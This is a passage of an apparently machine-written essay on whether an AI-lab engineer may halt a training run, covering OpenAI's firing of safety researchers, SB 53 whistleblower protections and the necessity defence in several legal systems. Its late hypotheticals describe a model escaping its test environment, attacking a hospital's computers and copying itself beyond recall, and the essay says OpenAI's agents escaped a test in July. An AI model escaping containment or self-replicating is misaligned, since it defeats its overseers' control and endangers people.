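Outsiders have mostly believed the researchers. Wiblin finds it suspicious that three people lost their jobs at the same hour for three different reasons. But one leak investigation could uncover different breaches by people who worked closely together, and an employer has ordinary reasons to dismiss them all at once. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi concludes that the public can't tell from OpenAI's description whether the company used a pretext or responded to a breach so serious that it had to act. He accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for its silence.

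OpenAI's history makes people less patient with that silence. In 2024 it had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, over an alleged leak. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that nobody outside knew what the information was. Aschenbrenner later said that he had sent three outside researchers a safety document after removing what he thought was sensitive, and that OpenAI considered part of what remained confidential. He also believed that the company was punishing him for taking security concerns to the board. An employee and employer can agree on which document was shared and still disagree about whether something in it was confidential.

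In their letter the three asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to drop its outside evaluators, and it has not dropped them. OpenAI later announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company, although METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings. METR has since hired Greenblatt. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Congressman Greg Casar promised to demand transparency from the company, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The published accounts of the dispute mention no lawsuit or agency findings.

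### Which facts would decide the case

The ethical question depends first on what, if anything, the three passed on, and whether they had permission. If Balesni sent Greenblatt only the cleaned-up proposal he was allowed to discuss, he did nothing wrong, and OpenAI wronged him if it knew that. If he misjudged one sentence, he made the kind of good-faith mistake OpenAI says it forgives.

If someone had instead knowingly given Greenblatt details of an unreleased architecture, that person would have a hard time meeting De George's conditions. Balesni's proposal had reached a board member and a senior executive by August, so the internal route still seemed open. Nobody needed the details to argue for readable models, since Greenblatt had made that argument publicly without them. The leaker would have a better case if executives had already rejected the proposal, or if OpenAI had been hiding from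 METR something that METR needed to know. If OpenAI assigned staff to work with outsiders and never told them clearly what they could share, it also bears some of the blame for their mistakes.

Legally, OpenAI didn't need a good reason to fire the three employees under the at-will rule, so a false accusation would not by itself make the dismissals unlawful. They would have to show that protected activity contributed to the decision. Given their work, they probably count as covered employees under SB 53. But the act doesn't protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt, so the employees' best claim would rest on what they told their superiors.

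Even that claim has a difficulty, because SB 53 protects the disclosure of information that an employee reasonably believes shows a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger. A proposal that all companies should keep their models readable may be too general to qualify. A memo reporting, with test results, that a particular OpenAI model could no longer be monitored would come much closer. A court would therefore want to see exactly what the employees wrote to their managers, and when.

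It would also want to know who decided to dismiss them, whether that person had read their warnings, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who used Signal for work. If the evidence showed that the warnings had contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired all three anyway. That would require telling the court what information they had mishandled.

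## Stopping the work and the defence of necessity

Suppose the company moves the engineer to another team after her refusal. A colleague is now tuning the looped model. The board has read her memo and sided with her managers, and the Attorney General has acknowledged her report but done nothing else. She still has access that would let her halt the training run, but nobody has authorised her to do so.

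### Deciding for everyone else

When the engineer refused to tune the model, her managers could still go ahead without her, and they did. If she halts the run, she decides for them, for the colleagues who want to carry on, and for anyone who might have benefited from the model. If she is wrong, they all bear the consequences, so evidence that justified refusing may not justify halting the run. The unilateralist's curse also applies in full, because one mistaken employee is enough to stop the work.

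If she may override her managers, people with the opposite fear may do so too. A colleague might believe that the model will speed up cancer research and that each month of delay leads to thousands of deaths. If the company paused the run for safety tests, he could restart it for much the same reasons she has for halting it. She would presumably tell him that he had no right to decide this alone.

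She can point out that he wants to bring strangers a benefit, while she wants to stop someone from exposing them to a risk of death, and most people think it is worse to endanger a person than to fail to help him. But that difference helps her only if the risk is real, and her colleague is as sure of his forecast as she is of hers.

### Defending strangers

The best moral argument for obstruction treats it as defence of others. If a man aims a revolver at a stranger, a bystander may knock it out of his hand without anyone's permission, and may break it if she has to. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a safety nonprofit, says AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", as Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports.

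Defensive force normally has to be necessary to stop the threat and proportionate to it. Proportionality is easy to show here, since halting a run costs money and the engineer fears mass death. If the company really is imposing a one-in-ten risk of death on strangers, it has no right to do so, and its ownership of the computers hardly matters.

However, anyone can see that the man has a gun, whereas the engineer's managers have read her evidence and think the training run is almost certainly safe. They also have a legitimate purpose. So does a lorry driver who exposes other people on the road to a small risk, and nobody may slash his tyres to protect them. Finally, the bystander who knocks the revolver away ends the threat, at least for the moment, but the company can restart its training run the next morning.

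### Error, escalation and trust

The company's response to the halt may matter more than the halt itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shock persuades the company to switch to the readable design, which by the engineer's figures would lower the risk of a fatal loss of control by six percentage points. That chance reduces the expected risk by 0.6 points. Suppose there is also a 40% chance that her managers respond by revoking safety staff's access to the training systems, which raises the risk by two points. That adds 0.8 points, so on balance she has made a disaster slightly more likely.

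The second possibility is serious because safety researchers need unusually sensitive access. They look inside unreleased models, try to make them misbehave, and sometimes have the power to pause them. Managers grant this access because they expect researchers not to use it against the company. If one researcher did, managers elsewhere would have a reason to restrict access for their own safety staff and outside evaluators, including people who would never have done the same.

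If the company restarts the run, the engineer's reasons for halting it will apply again, and only a more destructive act would stop it for longer. Someone who thinks that everyone may die can always find a reason to escalate. Stop AI, a group that protests outside AI companies, uses nonviolent methods, yet in late 2025 the San Francisco police warned that one of its members might be a violent threat to OpenAI, according to Gazetteer SF. One man's case is weak evidence about a movement, but before the engineer does anything, she should decide, while she is calm enough to commit to it, what she would never do.

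She also has no democratic mandate. Neither do her managers, but legislators could forbid them to train such a model, and California's legislators have chosen instead to require transparency and protect people who report dangers. The engineer might reply that no legislator has ever thought about looped models, and that most of the people at risk can't vote in California. Both points are fair, but they are arguments for better laws, and they support halting the run only if the danger will arrive before such laws can be passed.

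### Secrecy and punishment

Rawls expects people who commit civil disobedience to act openly and accept the penalty. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote from Birmingham jail in 1963 that whoever breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". Openness lets others examine the act and disagree with it. Accepting a penalty is good evidence of sincerity, and having to accept one deters people whose reasons are weak.

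The philosopher Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that principled lawbreaking doesn't always have to meet these conditions. She calls lawbreaking "uncivil" when it is covert, evasive, forcible or deliberately offensive, and she thinks it can still be justified and is sometimes a duty. The people who helped slaves escape through the Underground Railroad worked in secret, because announcing a rescue would have ended it. One of her arguments is that a law against helping doesn't always cancel our ordinary duty to rescue people in serious peril when we can do so without unreasonable risk or sacrifice. She still expects people who resist in this way to respect others' basic interests and to do no more harm than necessary.

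If Delmas is right, the engineer can't be condemned just because she obstructs the work by force or in secret. But the people who hid a runaway slave knew that he was a slave and what would happen to him if he was caught, while the engineer is relying on a disputed estimate. Delmas is also writing mainly about resistance to injustice, and the engineer's managers would say that she is resisting a technical judgment she doesn't share, not an injustice.

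The Underground Railroad also suggests that an act justifies only as much secrecy as it needs in order to work. The engineer couldn't warn her managers beforehand, because they would remove her access. Once she has halted the run, though, secrecy would mainly protect her from the consequences. If she immediately tells everyone what she did and why, they can check her reasons and undo the halt. Secretly corrupting the model instead would be much worse for safety, because her colleagues might spend weeks drawing false conclusions from their tests, and the company might release a model that nobody understood.

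She needn't accept whatever punishment follows, just as she needn't have when she refused the task. She can admit what she did and still contest the charge. A defendant who pleads necessity asks a court to decide in public whether she was justified, so she isn't evading the law.

### What necessity requires

Necessity is a defence for someone who broke the law because it was the only way to avert a greater harm. The best-known American version is section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute that the Institute adopted in 1962 and that influenced the criminal codes of 34 states over the next two decades. Under section 3.02, a person may do what she believes is necessary to avoid a harm to herself or anyone else, on three conditions:

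1. The harm she is trying to avoid is greater than the harm that the law she breaks is meant to prevent.
2. No other legal provision deals with the specific situation.
3. The legislature has not plainly shown that it meant to exclude the defence.

The court considers the defendant's own belief when deciding whether the act was necessary. But the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that the judge or jury compares the harms, and the defendant's belief doesn't count in that comparison. An engineer's sincere belief that a company's profits mattered more than human lives, or the reverse, would get no special weight.

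The common law is stricter. In *United States v. Schoon*, Judge Boochever (1991), writing for the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the defendant must have chosen the lesser evil, acted to prevent *imminent* harm, reasonably expected her act to prevent it directly, and had no legal alternative. A defendant who fails any one of these requirements loses the defence.

The Code's main innovation is that it doesn't mention imminence. Paul Robinson showed why this might matter with the example of a ship that springs a slow leak soon after leaving port. The captain unreasonably refuses to turn back. The leak won't threaten the ship for two days, but by then it will be too far out to reach land. If the crew may mutiny only when the danger is imminent, they may mutiny only when it is too late. (American courts have long accepted necessity as a defence for sailors who mutiny because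 they think their ship is unseaworthy. Boochever cites a case from 1834, which makes it one of the oldest American examples of employees defying an employer on safety grounds.)

Many legislatures have not followed the Code this far. Hawaii copied most of its wording but added "imminent", and Maine's *Competing harms* section requires imminent *physical* harm. California never enacted the Code. Under its standard jury instruction, the defendant must prove on the balance of probabilities that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, and didn't substantially contribute to the emergency.

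Germany's version, section 34 of its Criminal Code, requires a "present danger" that the defendant could not avert in any other way. German courts count a lasting danger as present if only prompt action can avert it, even when the harm may come later, so Robinson's crew would probably qualify. But the interest that the defendant protects must *substantially* outweigh the one she harms, and her act must be an appropriate means of averting the danger. In 2022 a local court in Flensburg accepted that climate change was a present danger, so it used section 34 to acquit a man who had occupied a tree to stop developers from felling it. A higher court overturned the acquittal the next year.

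| Question | Model Penal Code | Common law, as in *Schoon* | German section 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon must the harm come? | No express limit | It must be imminent | The danger must be present, though the harm may come later |
| Were there other options? | The defendant must believe the act is necessary | There must be no legal alternative | There must be no other way to avert the danger |
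| Would the act work? | The same belief covers this | She must reasonably expect a direct effect | It must be an appropriate means |
| How much greater must the avoided harm be? | Greater | Greater | Substantially greater |

### Careless beliefs

These versions also treat a careless belief differently. Under the Model Penal Code, someone is *reckless* if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligent* if she should have been aware of one and wasn't. In both cases her conduct must fall grossly short of what could be expected of someone in her situation. If she was reckless or negligent in judging that her act was necessary, or in causing the emergency, she loses the defence, but only for crimes that require no more than recklessness or negligence. The Code's explanatory notes give the example of a man who deliberately kills because he negligently believes he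 must do so to save his own life. The American Law Institute would treat him as a negligent killer, not a murderer.

Suppose the looped model had passed three sound tests, and the engineer halted the run after deciding not to read the results. She would be reckless. If she never thought to ask whether another team had tested it, she might be negligent. Under the Code, recklessness is enough for the crime of damaging property, so she would lose her defence to that charge if she had been reckless but would normally keep it if she had only been negligent. If the charge required knowledge, such as knowingly disrupting a computer system without permission, she could keep the defence in both cases.

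That follows from the sensible idea that the law should punish someone for the fault she actually had, though it looks generous to careless people. California's jury instruction instead requires a belief that a reasonable person would have shared, so she would lose the whole defence if either kind of carelessness made her belief unreasonable. German law is closer to the Code. A defendant who honestly but mistakenly believes in facts that would have justified her act can't normally be guilty of an intentional crime, though she can be guilty of a negligent one if the statute provides for it.

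### Protesters in court

Most defendants who claim necessity on behalf of strangers are protesters, and they usually lose. In December 1989 thirty people went into a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood on the walls and obstructed its work in protest against American involvement in El Salvador. Three of them were tried in *Schoon*, where the judge accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian but would not let them argue necessity.

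The appeals court upheld their convictions and ruled more broadly than the case required. It distinguished *direct* civil disobedience, which breaks or blocks the thing it opposes, from *indirect* civil disobedience, which breaks some other law to draw attention, and held that necessity is never a defence for the indirect kind. The court reasoned that a lawful government policy is not a harm that courts can recognise. Blocking a tax office could not stop killings in El Salvador unless Congress changed its mind, and the protesters could always have petitioned Congress, however small their chance of success. A second judge agreed that the three should lose but was not willing to rule the defence out for every such case.

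To illustrate direct civil disobedience, Boochever imagined protesters blocking the delivery of a suspected carcinogen that a city council had ordered to be added to the drinking water immediately. Halting a training run is much closer to this than to throwing fake blood around a tax office. The rule in *Schoon* therefore wouldn't automatically bar the engineer's defence, though she would still have to meet all four requirements.

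British judges are less interested in the distinction. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, protesters got into an airbase at Fairford in Gloucestershire, and some of them damaged fuel tankers and bomb trailers. In *R v. Jones* (2006), they argued before the House of Lords mainly that they had a right to use reasonable force to prevent the crime of aggressive war. The judges held that aggression, although a crime in international law, did not count as a crime for this defence. Lord Hoffmann added that people in a functioning state can take their disputes to the courts or to the voters, so even an honest and reasonable fear that others are acting unlawfully does not justify committing crimes. He would allow people to use force in an emergency when the authorities can't help in time.

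The Court of Appeal followed *Jones* in 2021 in the case of the Stansted 15, who had surrounded an aircraft in 2017 to stop a deportation flight. It quashed their convictions because prosecutors had used the wrong offence, but it rejected their claim of necessity. The court regarded their act as political even though they had acted directly on behalf of identifiable people. In *Necessity, Non-Violent Direct Activism, and the Stansted 15*, Cammiss, Hayes and Doherty call this approach "Hoffmann's Bargain" and think it is mistaken. Under the bargain, protesters who behave proportionately and accept the penalty can expect restraint from the state but not an acquittal on grounds of necessity.

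In 2018, the Court of Appeal freed three men jailed for blocking lorries near a fracking site in Lancashire, because their sentences had been too harsh for conscientious protesters (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2018). An English judge might likewise consider the engineer's motives when sentencing her, even after telling the jury to ignore them.

The Washington Supreme Court has been more sympathetic. In 2016 George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, stood on railway tracks in Spokane to protest against trains carrying coal and oil. A trial judge was willing to let him argue necessity, but the prosecutor persuaded a higher court to forbid it. In *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021), the state supreme court sided with Taylor, holding that a legal alternative has to be a *reasonable* one. Taylor had offered enough evidence that legal methods had failed in the past for a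 jury to decide whether he had any reasonable alternative, whereas under *Schoon* petitioning the legislature counts as an alternative however hopeless it is. The ruling allowed Taylor to argue necessity to a jury but didn't decide whether he had been justified.

### The Stop AI trial

A San Francisco jury has considered the defence in an AI case. On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The police offered to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. One of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first member of the group to stand trial in the city.

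Her lawyer planned to argue necessity and subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a witness, but a judge quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that the jury rejected her argument and convicted her in June 2026. She got 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven, and an order to stay 20 yards away from the building. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the jury had found her guilty on four counts, but her lawyer says the judge dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds.

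Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can say whether these jurors doubted that AI is dangerous, and their verdict doesn't bind later courts. They could have accepted all of Russell's testimony and still convicted Kaufmyn, because a chain on an office door on a Saturday doesn't stop computers in a data centre from training a model, and she could have kept protesting from the pavement. Kaufmyn said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences and mainly wanted to get her message out. King would have admired that, but her statement comes close to describing indirect civil disobedience.

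### If the engineer halted the run

An insider is in a better position than Kaufmyn, because she can reach the thing she is afraid of. She would probably still lose.

*Imminent harm.* The months between tuning and release weaken her defence of necessity, as they would her claim under British employment law. A California court is unlikely to call such a distant harm an emergency. Under the Code she could argue, like Robinson's crew, that she has to act before the danger arrives. But the crew's last chance to turn back comes on the first day, while people will have many chances to stop the looped model before its release.

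*No legal alternative.* She has been to the board and the Attorney General. She could still go to a federal authority or her member of Congress, warn the public without revealing the design, or wait and try again when there are test results. A lawsuit is less promising. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts that anyone could use the courts to prevent an AI catastrophe. If a court followed the Washington ruling, she could argue that some of these routes are futile, but she would struggle to show that all of them are when she has barely tried the remaining ones.

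The defence requires a direct causal link between the act and the prevention of harm. The company can restart the run, so halting it would prevent a disaster only if her managers then changed their minds. Under *Schoon*, an act that depends on someone else's later decision lacks that link. An insider's obstruction therefore has the same flaw as a sit-in, even though it stops the run itself.

Her defence is strongest on the requirement that she chose the lesser evil. If a jury accepted her figures, a few million dollars of wasted computing would weigh very little against a 10% chance of mass death. But the jurors would also hear her managers' figures, and they should compare the loss with what the halt itself would achieve, which may be only a one-night delay.

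SB 53 deals with this sort of danger and provides for safety frameworks, incident reports and protected disclosures, but it doesn't mention employees who shut things down. A prosecutor would say that the legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose reporting as the remedy. The engineer would answer that the statute's silence doesn't plainly show a purpose to exclude the defence. Her answer seems right under the Code's wording, though a judge who had already ruled against her on the other points wouldn't need to decide this one.

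California also denies the necessity defence to anyone who substantially contributed to the emergency, so the colleague who agreed to tune the model and then panicked would have a weaker defence than the engineer who refused.

### Changing the facts

A larger catastrophe would help her defence only a little. If the model threatened eight billion people instead of a thousand, she would have a stronger argument that she chose the lesser evil, but the other requirements would be as hard to meet as before. Her defence would improve much more if the harm were more imminent.

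Suppose the model is finished and running in a test. At three on a Sunday morning, the engineer sees from the logs that it has escaped from the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and is disabling computers at a hospital. She telephones the security team and her manager, but nobody answers. She pauses the model, losing a few hours' work, rings the hospital, and writes to everyone concerned to say what she has done and how to reverse it.

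Her defence of necessity is now about as strong as that defence ever gets, even though fewer people may die than she originally feared, perhaps one or two. The harm is already happening, no lawful route would be quick enough, and pausing the model stops the attack without anyone else having to agree. The harm done by pausing is trivial compared with a patient's life, and it is implausible that any legislature intended her to stand by.

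She may not need the defence of necessity. Traditional agency law lets an agent who can't reach her principal in an unforeseen emergency do what she reasonably thinks necessary to protect the interests in her charge, unless they have agreed otherwise. Her company would face enormous claims from the hospital, so she could say she was doing her job. But if her manager answers the phone and tells her to leave the model running until the test ends, she would be defying an order by stopping it, and would need necessity to justify her. I think it would, since calling the police is unlikely to stop a program within ten minutes.

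The defence lasts only as long as the emergency. By Monday morning the executives know what happened and can decide what to do, so she would need some other justification to lock them out of the system for a month.

The difficult AI cases are those that resemble the slow leak. Suppose the logs show the model copying itself to computers outside the company. It has hurt nobody and might not for a year, but by tomorrow no one will be able to recall the copies. German law could probably treat this as a present danger, and the Code would allow the defence if the other conditions held. A Californian judge would have to decide whether "emergency" refers to the harm or to the opportunity to stop it. The second reading seems better, because the defence exists to let people avert harm while they still can. But she would need evidence that the opportunity was closing, because accepting a general conviction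 that AI is approaching a point of no return would let people break the law whenever they liked.

### What she would owe the company

An acquittal would not stop the company from suing her. The Model Penal Code says expressly that its justifications leave civil remedies unaffected.

Necessity can still help a defendant in a claim for damage to property, but the result depends on whom the defendant was protecting. During a great fire in San Francisco in 1849, a city official called Geary had Surocco's house blown up to make a firebreak. Surocco sued for the goods he could have saved with more time. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court held that Geary owed nothing, because he had acted to save the city. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a shipowner protecting only his own ship had kept it tied to someone else's dock during a storm, and the dock was damaged.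 The Minnesota court thought he had behaved sensibly but made him pay for the damage.

An engineer who paused a model that was attacking a hospital could rely on *Surocco*. She probably couldn't rely on it for halting the training run, because this defence too applies only to disasters that are imminent or reasonably appear to be. Section 904 of the German Civil Code takes a middle course. An owner must put up with damage to his property if it is necessary to avert a present danger of much greater damage, but he can claim compensation afterwards.

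Necessity is seldom a defence to a claim for breach of contract. The court asks whether the employee kept her promise, and her reasons for breaking it mostly don't matter. Contract law excuses people when an unexpected event makes performance impracticable, but an employee can easily leave a training run alone. Contract law also refuses to enforce promises that offend public policy. That would cover a promise to stand by while a program attacks a hospital, but hardly a promise not to interfere with lawful work. The law is less harsh than this sounds, because damages for breach are meant to compensate, not punish. Someone can, like the shipowner in the storm, do the right thing and still owe money for it.

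In practice the company is more likely to dismiss her than to sue for breach, and under the at-will rule it doesn't need to show that she breached anything. She would have to rely on the public-policy exception. Kevin Gardner, who drove an armoured truck in Spokane, did this successfully in *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996). His employer had an absolute rule against leaving the truck, and fired him after he left it to help a woman who was running from a man with a knife. The Washington Supreme Court held that the dismissal violated a clear public policy in favour of saving human life, but limited its ruling to cases where someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An engineer in Seattle who paused the attack on the hospital would have a good precedent. If she had halted the training run instead, the company's lawyers would argue that nobody was in imminent danger.
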